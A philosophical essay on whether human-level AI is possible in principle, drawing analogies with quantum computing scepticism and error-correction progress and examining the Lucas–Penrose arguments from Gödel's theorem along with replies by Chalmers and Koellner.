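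In his lecture *The Mathematicians' Misconception*, Deutsch (2018) still described his result as a proof of Turing's conjecture, corrected so that the universal machine is a quantum computer. He recalled that the paper's referee had objected that the proof was about physics, not Turing's conjecture. The existence argument needs just such a result about physics. But Deutsch also said in the lecture that quantum theory will not be the final theory of physics, so a proof from quantum theory cannot settle what every physical system can do.

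Still, the premise seems likely to be true of brains, which operate at ordinary temperatures and energies, where quantum theory has passed demanding tests. Anyone who rejects it must suppose that the brain does something no computer can simulate. Roger Penrose, arguing from Gödel's theorem, has proposed physics that would allow this. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that nobody has shown any such mechanism to be physically realizable. It attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, but that explanation is circular because such a mechanism would refute the thesis. The lack of a working example is better evidence against these mechanisms than the thesis is.

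### From a simulation in principle to a machine that someone could build

In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch writes that a computer can emulate any physical object "provided it is given enough time and memory". The proviso is essential because he defines a universal computer as one that receives as much extra memory as it needs. He notes that no universal computer would exist if the definition included limits on time and memory.

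A finite amount of information could still be absurdly large. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, large enough to hold a brain, the black hole formula in the 1985 paper allows so many states that specifying one could take about 10⁶⁸ bits, roughly a billion billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. This is only an upper limit, and an actual brain needs far less.

Ordinary computers face a further problem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, but the time it takes can grow exponentially. The most direct method tracks 2ⁿ numbers for *n* two-state particles, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) estimate that a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and object that nobody could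 ever obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate them. A quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth, but people have disputed whether anyone could build one large enough to be useful.

The usual answer is that a brain simulation doesn't need to track every particle. An emulator on a phone can run games written for a 1980s console by reproducing the console chip's instructions, without simulating its atoms. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. If each carries about one signal a second and nothing else matters, a simulation might need around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ steps a second, which the largest supercomputers can manage.

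A brain may be harder to copy than the console. The console's designers deliberately made its instructions independent of the details of the silicon. Nobody designed the brain that way, so chemical processes inside each neuron might also matter. But people go on thinking while their brains replace molecules and lose cells, so human performance can't depend on the exact state of every particle. The necessary amount of detail must lie somewhere between these two extremes, and where it lies is a question for neuroscience that the existence argument doesn't answer. Engineers might also reach human-level performance without copying a brain, but the argument doesn't show what resources that would take either.

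Deutsch has a different reason for optimism. He argues in "Creative Blocks" that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for how to achieve it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". This inference is too quick, because those differences act on an animal that already has an ape's brain, with its vision, memory and ability to learn, and a programmer has to supply an equivalent of all that. A small amount of information can also be hard to find, as the 256-bit key shows.

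### Whether a digital computer would do

By itself, the existence of brains shows that some physical object can perform at human level, but not that a digital computer could. Deutsch counts a task as impossible if a device for it could exist but nothing could ever construct one from naturally occurring resources. Brains can be constructed this way, since they develop during pregnancy from nutrients in food. Their existence doesn't guarantee the same for a digital computer that performs at human level, so the step from brains to computers has to rest on universality.

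If universality failed, defenders of the existence argument could still claim that human-level AI is possible in non-digital machines that use the brain's own physical process. This position is reasonable, but nearly everyone trying to build human-level AI is using digital computers, and the argument would no longer imply that any of them could succeed.

Deutsch does not expect to need this fallback. In "Creative Blocks" he wrote that he and most researchers in quantum computation do not find it plausible that quantum effects explain the brain's unique abilities, though he left out the reasons for lack of space. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether an explanation of consciousness would involve quantum mechanics, he answered "No". Even if the brain did use quantum computation, a quantum computer could simulate it. An ordinary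 computer could too, in principle, but perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

### Rapaport's weaker claim

Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* defends a more modest position that does not depend on any physical theory. He wrote it as the "yes" side of a planned debate book, in which the logician Selmer Bringsjord was to argue "no". He treats AI as the study of whether, and to what extent, cognition is computable. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. None of the proposed arguments is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is not computable. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed. He does not quite claim that it will, and he leaves physical limits aside.

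A proof that cognition is uncomputable would need both mathematics and evidence about what people can do. General acceptance is an imperfect test of whether a proof is sound, since physicists long accepted von Neumann's flawed argument against hidden variables.

The lack of a proof also doesn't show that something is possible. Squaring the circle was impossible long before anyone proved it in 1882. And people can have good mathematical reasons to expect failure without a proof, as they do for fast methods of solving NP-complete problems. Rapaport's claim is therefore strongest as a reply to people who think they already have a proof. If human-level AI had not arrived by 2200 and no impossibility proof had won acceptance, his position would not justify inferring that an undiscovered theorem was responsible. The cause might equally be a physical limit, the amount of computation required, or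 a decision to stop trying.

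## The view that failure would need no theorem

Nobody has yet built a large, fully error-corrected quantum computer, although no known law of physics forbids one. In 2010 the physicist Emanuel Knill reported a suggestion that, for this reason, failure to build one "would reveal new physics". People who expect a failure of AI to reveal a barrier use the same reasoning.

Dyakonov (2012), in *State of the Art and Prospects for Quantum Computing*, mocked this reasoning with a story about Nasreddin Hodja, a wise man of Turkish legend. Nasreddin gets a ten-year grant from the Sultan to teach his donkey to read. For his first progress report, he puts breadcrumbs between the pages of a book and shows the donkey turning the pages with its hooves. Dyakonov wrote that a more sophisticated Nasreddin could add that no theorem forbids donkeys to read, so the project's failure would reveal new laws of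 nature.

People know roughly why donkeys can't read. Reading takes language, an eye for small differences in shape and years of instruction, and donkeys lack most of the abilities this requires. No single principle or law of nature explains all of this, yet the Sultan could fund the project for a thousand years and get nothing. Deutsch holds that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge. He might answer that someone who knew enough could rebuild a donkey's brain, but that wouldn't help Nasreddin. A project can fail permanently, for reasons people understand well enough, without any theorem or undiscovered law.

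### Dyakonov's doubts about error correction

The bits of a quantum computer are called *qubits*, and small disturbances, or *noise*, constantly alter their states. According to the *threshold theorem*, error correction can remove errors faster than they arise if the error rate is below a certain constant and errors on different qubits are mostly independent.

Dyakonov objected that real devices can only approximate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes, for example, that qubits never interact by accident and that devices make no systematic errors. He complained that nobody had worked out how good the approximation must be, and he suspected that the required precision grows with the size of the computation, which would rule out large machines. He also pointed to slow progress. In 2002 a panel of experts advising the US government set a goal of running an advanced error-correcting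 code on about 50 qubits by 2012, but in 2012 experimenters were correcting errors on three to eight.

Dyakonov described a box of hard balls to show how a physical process can be hopeless without breaking any law. The balls all start on the left side, and after a while someone reverses every velocity at once. By Newton's laws, the balls should retrace their paths and gather on the left again. But each collision magnifies any small error. If the error grows tenfold each time, undoing 10 collisions takes a precision of one part in ten billion, and undoing 1,000 takes one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

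Dyakonov admitted that this example is not directly relevant to quantum computers. Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 14* that quantum states evolve linearly, so small errors add up instead of multiplying. A hundred operations with an error of one part in 10,000 each produce a total error of at most about one part in 100.

The box of balls also fails for a somewhat general reason, since the same instability affects every such box. If Dyakonov's suspicion about precision were correct, precision would be a barrier too, though one that followed from familiar laws rather than a new one. The donkey is a better example of a failure without a general reason.

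### What Aaronson asked the sceptics to explain

Aaronson doesn't assume that quantum computers are possible. If they turned out to be impossible for some fundamental reason, he told his students, that would be "by far the most exciting thing that could happen for us", because it would change physics, while success would only confirm existing theories. He objects, though, to the complaint that quantum computing works on paper but not in practice. If an idea fails in the real world, one of its assumptions must be false, and he wants critics to find out which.

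Aaronson made a similar point in his reply to the donkey story, *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*. He asked what else would have to be true of physics if large quantum computers were impossible. Would there be a fast way to simulate quantum systems on an ordinary computer, at least for every system that can plausibly arise in nature?

Barak, in *The different forms of quantum computing skepticsm*, calls a world like this "Skepticland". There, an ordinary computer can match any physical device using modestly more resources, so enlarging a quantum computer must require exponentially more of some resource that nobody has yet identified. Dyakonov proposed no such explanation, and Aaronson complained that he had demanded a defense only from supporters of quantum computing.

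Aaronson still conceded that something may never work even though no general principle forbids it, because the reasons may be "too messy to articulate". A reader's comment on his 2019 blog post, *Quanta of Solace*, gives the example of trying to reach the Moon by stacking Lego bricks. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared early AI research to climbing a tree to get there.) Anyone can stack 20 bricks and combine two such stacks to make 40, but as the doubling continues, the weight crushes the bottom bricks, tiny misalignments accumulate, and a slight movement of the air makes the column buckle. Each problem needs its own solution, and there is no guarantee that anyone could find or afford them all.

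But a rocket can reach the Moon even if Lego can't, and Aaronson pointed out that a serious experimenter in Nasreddin's place would move on from donkeys to parrots, elephants and gorillas, and might eventually build a machine that reads pages with a camera. An untidy obstacle usually blocks only one route. For human-level AI to fail permanently for untidy reasons, either every route must have its own obstacle, or something must stop people from trying the remaining routes.

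### Kalai's proposed principle

The mathematician Gil Kalai also doubts that large quantum computers are possible, but he has proposed a principle that would prevent them. It concerns *entangled* qubits, whose joint state can't be captured by describing each qubit separately. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), Kalai revisits a conjecture he first made in 2006.

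An operation that entangles two qubits has some probability *t* of scrambling both, leaving them in a completely random state. Engineers can also entangle two qubits indirectly, by entangling each with a third qubit and then measuring the third. In a simple version of the standard noise model, this indirect procedure scrambles both end qubits only if both operations go wrong, which has probability *t*². If *t* is 0.5%, this happens once in 40,000 attempts. Kalai conjectures that this improvement is physically impossible, and that the joint error stays about as likely as in a direct operation, roughly once in 200 attempts.

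For large groups of entangled qubits, the conjecture implies that errors come in bursts. Kalai analyses a model in which any given pair of qubits suffers an error 0.5% of the time, and a third of those errors hit both. In a large group, a quarter or more of the qubits must then fail together at least once every 900 rounds or so. If errors were independent, such a burst would be too rare to matter. Error-correcting codes can repair scattered errors but not bursts this large.

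Barak finds the idea implausible, because nature would seemingly have to "know" that two distant objects belong to the same quantum computer. Kalai replies that the physical processes that create entanglement also inevitably create correlated noise, so the noise doesn't have to detect anything.

Kalai arrived at the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and he writes that he never regarded it, on its own, as a reason for anyone to change their mind about quantum computers. He doesn't expect a mathematical proof that they are impossible, or a derivation from a universally accepted physical principle. He also thinks the noise may come largely from mechanisms that experimenters already treat as engineering problems, so the principle and the messy list of obstacles could describe the same thing. Unlike Dyakonov, he accepts that sceptics must also explain how ordinary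 computers could simulate realistic quantum systems.

Experiments have so far gone against Kalai's forecasts. He argues separately that ordinary noise, even without bursts, makes today's small quantum computers easy for ordinary computers to imitate. On that basis, he predicted in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) that near-term experiments would fail to demonstrate good error-correcting codes or "quantum supremacy", which means performing a task infeasible for ordinary computers. Later that year, Google announced that it had achieved quantum supremacy. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), Kalai predicted that such claims would prove false, and he still disputes the statistics behind them.

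The evidence from error correction is more direct. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* recounts that the first codes, in the 1990s, changed the outlook only "from hopeless to daunting", because they worked only if fewer than one operation in 10,000 went wrong. Later codes tolerated more errors, but the American Physical Society (2024) reported that adding qubits had still typically raised the error rate. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, lowered the error rate by adding qubits. They spread the information of one protected qubit over a square grid of physical qubits, up to seven by seven. Adding two rows and two columns to the grid cut the protected qubit's error rate by a factor of about 2.14.

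The standard theory predicts this for low enough noise, and it counts against Kalai's 2019 forecast. It doesn't yet refute his conjecture about bursts, because bursts might become the main source of errors only once ordinary errors are rare. Kalai maintains that nobody can create the state of a 15-by-15 grid with noise as benign as error correction requires. If the trend continued to that size, the error rate would be about 21 times lower than for the seven-by-seven grid, but if Kalai is right, the improvement should presumably stop before then. Experimenters can check this, whereas Dyakonov expressed doubts without giving them a number to test.

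### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In both fields, a critic can grant that no known law forbids the machine and still expect failure. Pointing out that the critic has no theorem is not a sufficient answer.

However, supporters of quantum computing have a precise theory that predicts success. In the comments on *Quanta of Solace*, a reader compared forecasts of exponential progress to a mistake by Pierre de Fermat. The primes 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 all have the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1. Fermat guessed that every number of this form is prime, but the next one, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417. Aaronson replied that what mathematicians know about primes should lead us to expect such a formula to fail, while quantum mechanics leads us to expect quantum computers to work. He added that nobody had observed a violation of quantum mechanics since its discovery in the 1920s.

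No comparable theory of intelligence exists. AI researchers have fitted curves that relate computing power and data to how well a model predicts text, but no accepted theory implies how much of either would be enough to match a person. An extrapolation from test scores is therefore more like Fermat's guess than a prediction from quantum mechanics, although it could still be right.

The same gap appears in estimates of computing time. Aaronson notes that under the threshold theorem, the slowdown from error correction grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. The existence argument for AI comes with no such estimate. If a quantum computer met every condition of the threshold theorem and still failed, physicists would have to conclude that something was wrong with quantum theory or with the proof. But AI researchers who built a machine with as much computing power as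 a brain, and found that it still couldn't match a person, would learn only that it had the wrong program.

The comparison also fails in a way that favours AI, because there are billions of human brains, whereas nobody has found a large-scale quantum computer in nature.

### Untidy reasons why AI might fail

The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Even if a suitable program exists, several ordinary causes could keep people from ever running it, and each would leave different evidence.

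A quantum computer might cost too much. Barak supposes a price of $1,000 per qubit, at which a million-qubit machine would cost $1 billion. He doubts that its known uses would justify the expense, but notes that a single new algorithm could change that.

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers made this kind of argument about AI in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that computation is a physical process in which moving data takes more and more resources relative to the calculations themselves. Steady improvements in AI already require exponentially growing resources, he wrote, and chips will soon stop improving fast enough to supply them. Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on making AI programs run efficiently, replied that current systems waste much of their hardware's capacity, and that developers had trained the existing models on older chips than the ones then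 being installed.

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary. One high-end AI chip from 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and costs roughly $30,000. On Carlsmith's lower figure, running a human-level machine would be cheap. On the higher one it would take a million such chips, or about $30 billion, which is expensive but not impossible. This is evidence against the idea that such a machine would cost too much to run, but it doesn't answer Dettmers, whose argument is mainly about the cost of developing one.

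If strong AI failed because of cost, people in 2200 would see a long record of each improvement costing more than the last, until nobody would pay for the next one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an economic study in which the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If that continued, the same rate of progress in 2200 would take about ten thousand times as much research effort as now. But a cheaper method can end this kind of failure. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, but never managed to build it. Barak believes that friction was a large part of the difficulty. Electronic computers later avoided that problem.

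People might also be unable to find the design, however much they spent. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be *cognitively closed* to a subject, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand that subject. McGinn thought that human minds are cognitively closed to the link between the brain and consciousness. He didn't think the link was supernatural, and another kind of mind might understand it easily.

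Fisher and Severini group McGinn with those who think that intelligence may be inherently biological, but his argument was about what people can understand, not what they can build. To apply it to AI, we would have to assume that intelligence, like consciousness, is beyond human understanding, and that nobody can build what they don't understand. The second assumption looks false, because farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and AI developers already train networks whose inner workings they can't explain.

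If closure were responsible for the failure, more money, faster chips and new generations of researchers would make no difference, and automated searches for a design would fail too. Even then, people couldn't be sure that closure was the reason, because a mind that can never have the right idea is hard to tell apart from one that hasn't had it yet.

Funding could also end. Dyakonov expected this to happen to quantum computing because big bubbles in science typically last about 20 years, the field's supporters were growing older, and younger researchers would want something new. Governments might instead ban AI research as too dangerous. In either case, progress would have continued until the funding ended or the ban began, and anyone could later resume the work where it had stopped. A halt would be hard to sustain until 2200. Fisher and Severini stress the pressure on states and companies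 to build strong AI first, which the computer scientist Vernor Vinge had pointed out in 1993. A ban would have to withstand that pressure in every capable country for well over a century.

Finally, a war, pandemic or other disaster might end industrial civilisation. This would stop AI along with air travel, chip manufacturing and most of modern medicine, so the survivors would have no special reason to ask why AI had failed.

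These causes can combine. Rising costs might drive away investors just before someone would have found a cheaper method. The pattern of failures would still help identify the cause. If dozens of unrelated designs stalled at the same level of ability, with plenty of money and hardware left, a common cause would be likely, and scientists would have good reason to look for a barrier. If the designs failed at different points and for different reasons, or if people stopped building them, a mix of causes would be a better explanation.

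### Who has to prove what

In 2019 Aaronson said that progress in quantum computing "puts the ball firmly in the court" of people who believe it can't work on a large scale. Fisher and Severini instead put the burden on people who believe human-level AI is on the horizon. They argue that these optimists must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. This asks for too much, since one invention can arrive while technology in general slows down. But they are right that predicting the arrival of human-level AI requires its own evidence.

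The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says that human-level AI is impossible in principle has to identify a barrier and explain why it doesn't apply to brains. Anyone who says that it will arrive by a certain date has to argue that people can find the design, can pay for it and will keep trying. The existence of brains doesn't establish any of this. Failure by 2200 would not prove that there is an undiscovered principle unless we could rule out that the design was beyond human understanding, that it was too expensive, that people stopped trying and that civilization collapsed.

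People who predict failure without offering a theorem still have to support their claim. Dyakonov, in *Quantum Computing*, concluded in 2001 that nobody would build a working quantum computer in the foreseeable future, and in 2012 he wrote that the whole story was nearing its end. Twelve years later the field was still active, and Google's researchers had brought their error rates below the threshold. That counts against his forecast about the field, but it doesn't weaken his technical doubts, because he never specified how precisely the theorem's assumptions had to hold. Someone who predicts that AI will fail for messy reasons should name at least some of those reasons and say what evidence would show the prediction was wrong.

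## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest proposed barrier to human-level AI comes from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Aaronson (2013) notes in *Penrose* that the argument was familiar enough by 1950 for Turing to rebut it. It appeals to people because it names a definite task that they can do and that every program supposedly fails.

### A true sentence that a system cannot prove

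A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a program can check whether something is a proof. The standard example for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor disprovable within it.

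Gödel constructed such a statement by turning claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 5. The formula "0 = 0" then gets the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430, and anyone can recover the formula by factoring 2,430 into primes. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a question of arithmetic, like whether one number divides another. The system can therefore express the claim that a certain formula has no proof.

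The next step makes a formula refer to itself. One formula with a blank, *x*, means "putting the number *x* into the blank of formula number *x* gives a formula with no proof". This formula has its own number, say *k*. Putting *k* into the blank gives a new formula, G. G is true exactly when putting *k* into the blank of formula number *k* gives a formula with no proof. That formula is G itself, so G is true exactly when the system cannot prove it.

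If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. That amounts to denying G, so the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so the system can prove the statement "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it can't do. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

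### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the first detailed argument in print from Gödel's theorem against machine minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't produce as true.
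3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but this would produce a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences indefinitely. Lucas replies that some finite rule must generate all these additions, so the machine with that rule still corresponds to a formal system and also has an unprovable sentence. He compares the dispute to a game in which the defender of machine minds names any machine, and Lucas finds something it can't do.

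Lucas later explained in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003) that he chose Gödel's theorem over Turing's theorem about the halting problem because Gödel's raises questions about truth. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. Lucas's conclusion was narrower. He accepted that engineers could one day simulate any piece of mind-like behaviour, and even outdo people at it, but he thought no single machine could reproduce all mind-like behaviour. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated device made of "valves and relays" might start to think for itself and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its makers had created a mind,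 and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". So even if Lucas's argument works, it doesn't show that nobody could ever build something that thinks as well as a person.

### What people can see that the machine can't

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows a person that G is true *if* the system is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. To outdo the machine, the person must also know that the system is consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose "defeaters" Rapaport borrowed, points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that if a sound formal system did capture all our mathematical reasoning, we could prove the conditional but not the system's consistency. He argues that this is unsurprising, since such a system might be as complex as a brain, and nobody can determine the consistency of every system.

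Even when a list of axioms is short, we may be unable to see whether it is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) considers adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about how the primes are distributed, to Peano Arithmetic as an extra axiom. He explains that the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could simply see whether the system is consistent could settle the hypothesis.

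Lucas knew that he needed the machine to be consistent. He argued that we can call it consistent "provided we are", because it is supposed to be a model of us. He defended human consistency by arguing that one can derive any statement from a contradiction, but people don't assert just anything, and they drop a contradiction when they notice it. He thought their inconsistencies were mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions.

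This is a reasonable defence of people, but they can learn nothing from it about a particular machine unless they already know that the machine is an accurate model of them. Defeating a poor model proves nothing about better ones. If the model is accurate, they may be unable to discover this by mathematical reasoning. They might discover it by studying brains, but Chalmers points out that this would bring in outside evidence. A machine could also learn from outside evidence, without contradiction, that its own system is consistent.

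### Turing's reply

Turing discussed the argument in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He granted that any given machine must fail to answer some questions, but objected that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. People often get answers wrong too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. And a person who can answer a question that one machine can't hasn't outdone every machine, since another may be able to answer it.

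Lucas replied to the last point that he never claimed to defeat all machines at once. His opponent has to say which machine is equivalent to a mind, and one failure is enough to show that this machine isn't. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer Turing's first objection. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the objection in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can consistently say that it is true, but this doesn't show that they have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacks.

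Turing's remark about human error also matters because Gödel's theorem limits only systems that never contradict themselves. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to the physicist Roger Penrose, Aaronson describes how he judges whether systems are consistent. He is very confident that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him, but he has no idea about set theory with certain very large infinities added. He reaches these judgments by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from using the same fallible method.

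Lucas thought one could "do a Goedel" on a machine of this kind as well, because a machine that adopts new axioms provisionally, and drops them when they lead to trouble, still follows definite rules. But this requires treating the machine's considered output as a consistent set of theorems, and consistency isn't guaranteed if the machine sometimes keeps a false axiom for years, as people have done.

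### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that the human mind can never solve, or both.

Suppose some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an idealised human mind could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the machine can't produce. The mind can't prove this statement either, and it can't disprove it, because it proves only true statements. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are mathematical truths it can never prove.

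Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't claim to have proved either. He accepted that a machine equivalent to the mind might exist. He wrote that if it did, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

Koellner makes this precise in a formal system that has axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mind can prove. The disjunction is a theorem of the system. But the logician William Reinhardt showed that assuming the mind is equivalent to some machine doesn't produce a contradiction in the system. Timothy Carlson later showed that even assuming the mind *knows* it is equivalent to some machine doesn't produce one. A contradiction appears only if the mind knows which machine it is equivalent to. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery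 will win without knowing which one.

Koellner's axioms seem to cover everything that Lucas assumed, and they are generous to him. If they state his assumptions fairly, his conclusion cannot be derived from those assumptions without some further principle.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book first argues that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this but sees no threat to AI in it, since mathematicians might rely on a sound procedure without knowing that it is sound. Penrose thought people could check such a procedure by examining its axioms and rules individually. Chalmers replies that the procedure might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians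 can translate such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which most reviewers missed and which doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Penrose (1996) restated it in roughly this form in his reply to the reviewers. A mathematician considers a formal system F and uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use".

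1. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that she is F.
2. She trusts her own methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so on the same supposition F′ is sound too.
4. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
6. But she has just derived it, using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ should be able to prove it.
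7. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same goes for any other system she might consider.

Chalmers found this argument much better than the earlier ones and could see no quick refutation. He came to think the mistake is in the second step, where the mathematician relies on knowing that her own reasoning is sound. Working from a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this kind of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers.

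Suppose a thinker can do basic arithmetic, knows what she believes, and knows that she accepts the logical consequences of her beliefs. She is also completely certain that her beliefs are consistent. Gödel's technique lets us construct a sentence H that is true exactly when she doesn't believe H. If she believed H, she would believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she doesn't, because that follows from H. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent. She is certain that they aren't, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But in that case H is true, and having worked this out, she believes it, which makes her beliefs inconsistent.

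This derivation doesn't require the thinker to be a machine. A thinker with an immaterial soul, or a brain that performs uncomputable operations, would reach the same contradiction. Penrose derives a contradiction from two assumptions, that the mathematician is a formal system and that she knows she is sound, and he rejects the first. Chalmers argues that we should reject the second instead, because it leads to a contradiction even without the first. People may well be sound, but they can't be unassailably certain of it.

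Penrose replied that a thinker can trust herself without contradiction if she limits the kind of statement she makes. He imagined a being that pronounces only on whether particular programs run forever, and is always right. The being can privately reflect that it is always right, but it never has to pronounce on Chalmers's sentence H, because H is about the being's beliefs and doesn't claim that some program runs forever. Penrose said his own argument uses only pronouncements of this limited kind.

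The example shows that trusting oneself need not lead to contradiction. However, the mathematician in Penrose's argument also reasons about whether F is sound and what follows if she is F, and these are claims about truth and provability in general. Reasoning about such claims without restriction can lead to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). The argument therefore depends on whether any consistent set of rules for "true" and "provable" would allow all of Penrose's steps.

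In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) examines the argument in DTK, a system with such rules. DTK avoids the liar paradox by treating some sentences as *indeterminate*, neither true nor false. Someone who proves a sentence in DTK may call it true or known only if it is determinate. Koellner finds that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and that nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's disjunction there. He also gives reasons to think other plausible theories of truth would not help. According to *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

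The philosophers Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan have partly defended Penrose. In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they argue that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one reads the relevant formulas as being about arithmetic only, though they concede that the argument remains partly inconclusive. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, then derive a result that they take to show that mind and machine differ. For any formal system, at least one of these holds:

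- People can know some mathematical statement that the system can't prove.
- People can know some statement outside pure mathematics that the system can't prove.
- The system can prove some mathematical statement that people can't know.

In the last case, the machine would be better at mathematics than people in at least one respect, and people could never know whether it was consistent. Even this sympathetic reading of Penrose therefore allows for a machine that surpasses every mathematician, which an engineer would hardly count as a failure of AI.

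### The physics that would exempt brains

Lucas didn't say what in the brain lets people escape the limits of machines. Penrose tried to answer that question, and Aaronson admires him for it. Aaronson thinks anyone who holds that brains differ fundamentally from computers should name a physical property that explains the difference. He considers Penrose almost the only sceptic who has tried, and one of the few who see that known physics can't provide one.

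Penrose looked for the new ingredient in quantum measurement. A particle can be in a superposition of two places, but a measurement always finds it in one. Penrose believes superpositions collapse by themselves because of gravity. Two arrangements of mass would curve space and time differently, and he argues that a superposition of them can't last long. The collapse takes roughly ħ/*E*, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum theory and *E* is a gravitational energy that depends on how much the two arrangements differ. By his estimates, a single proton could stay in two places for millions of years, but a barely visible droplet of water would collapse in less than a millionth of a second.

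He also proposed that the result of a collapse follows from a rule that no computer can simulate. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that brains use such collapses in *microtubules*, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton.

Experiments can test the part about gravity. In 2016 Aaronson was looking forward to results from the physicist Dirk Bouwmeester's group, which was working on a test of Penrose's idea. Another test uses a related model by the physicist Lajos Diósi, in which random collapses jostle charged particles and make them emit faint radiation. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a sensitive detector under about 1,400 metres of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy had not found the radiation that the simplest version of the model predicts. That result rules out the simplest version, but not Penrose's idea in general. He doesn't specify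 in detail how a collapse unfolds, so his idea doesn't necessarily predict the radiation.

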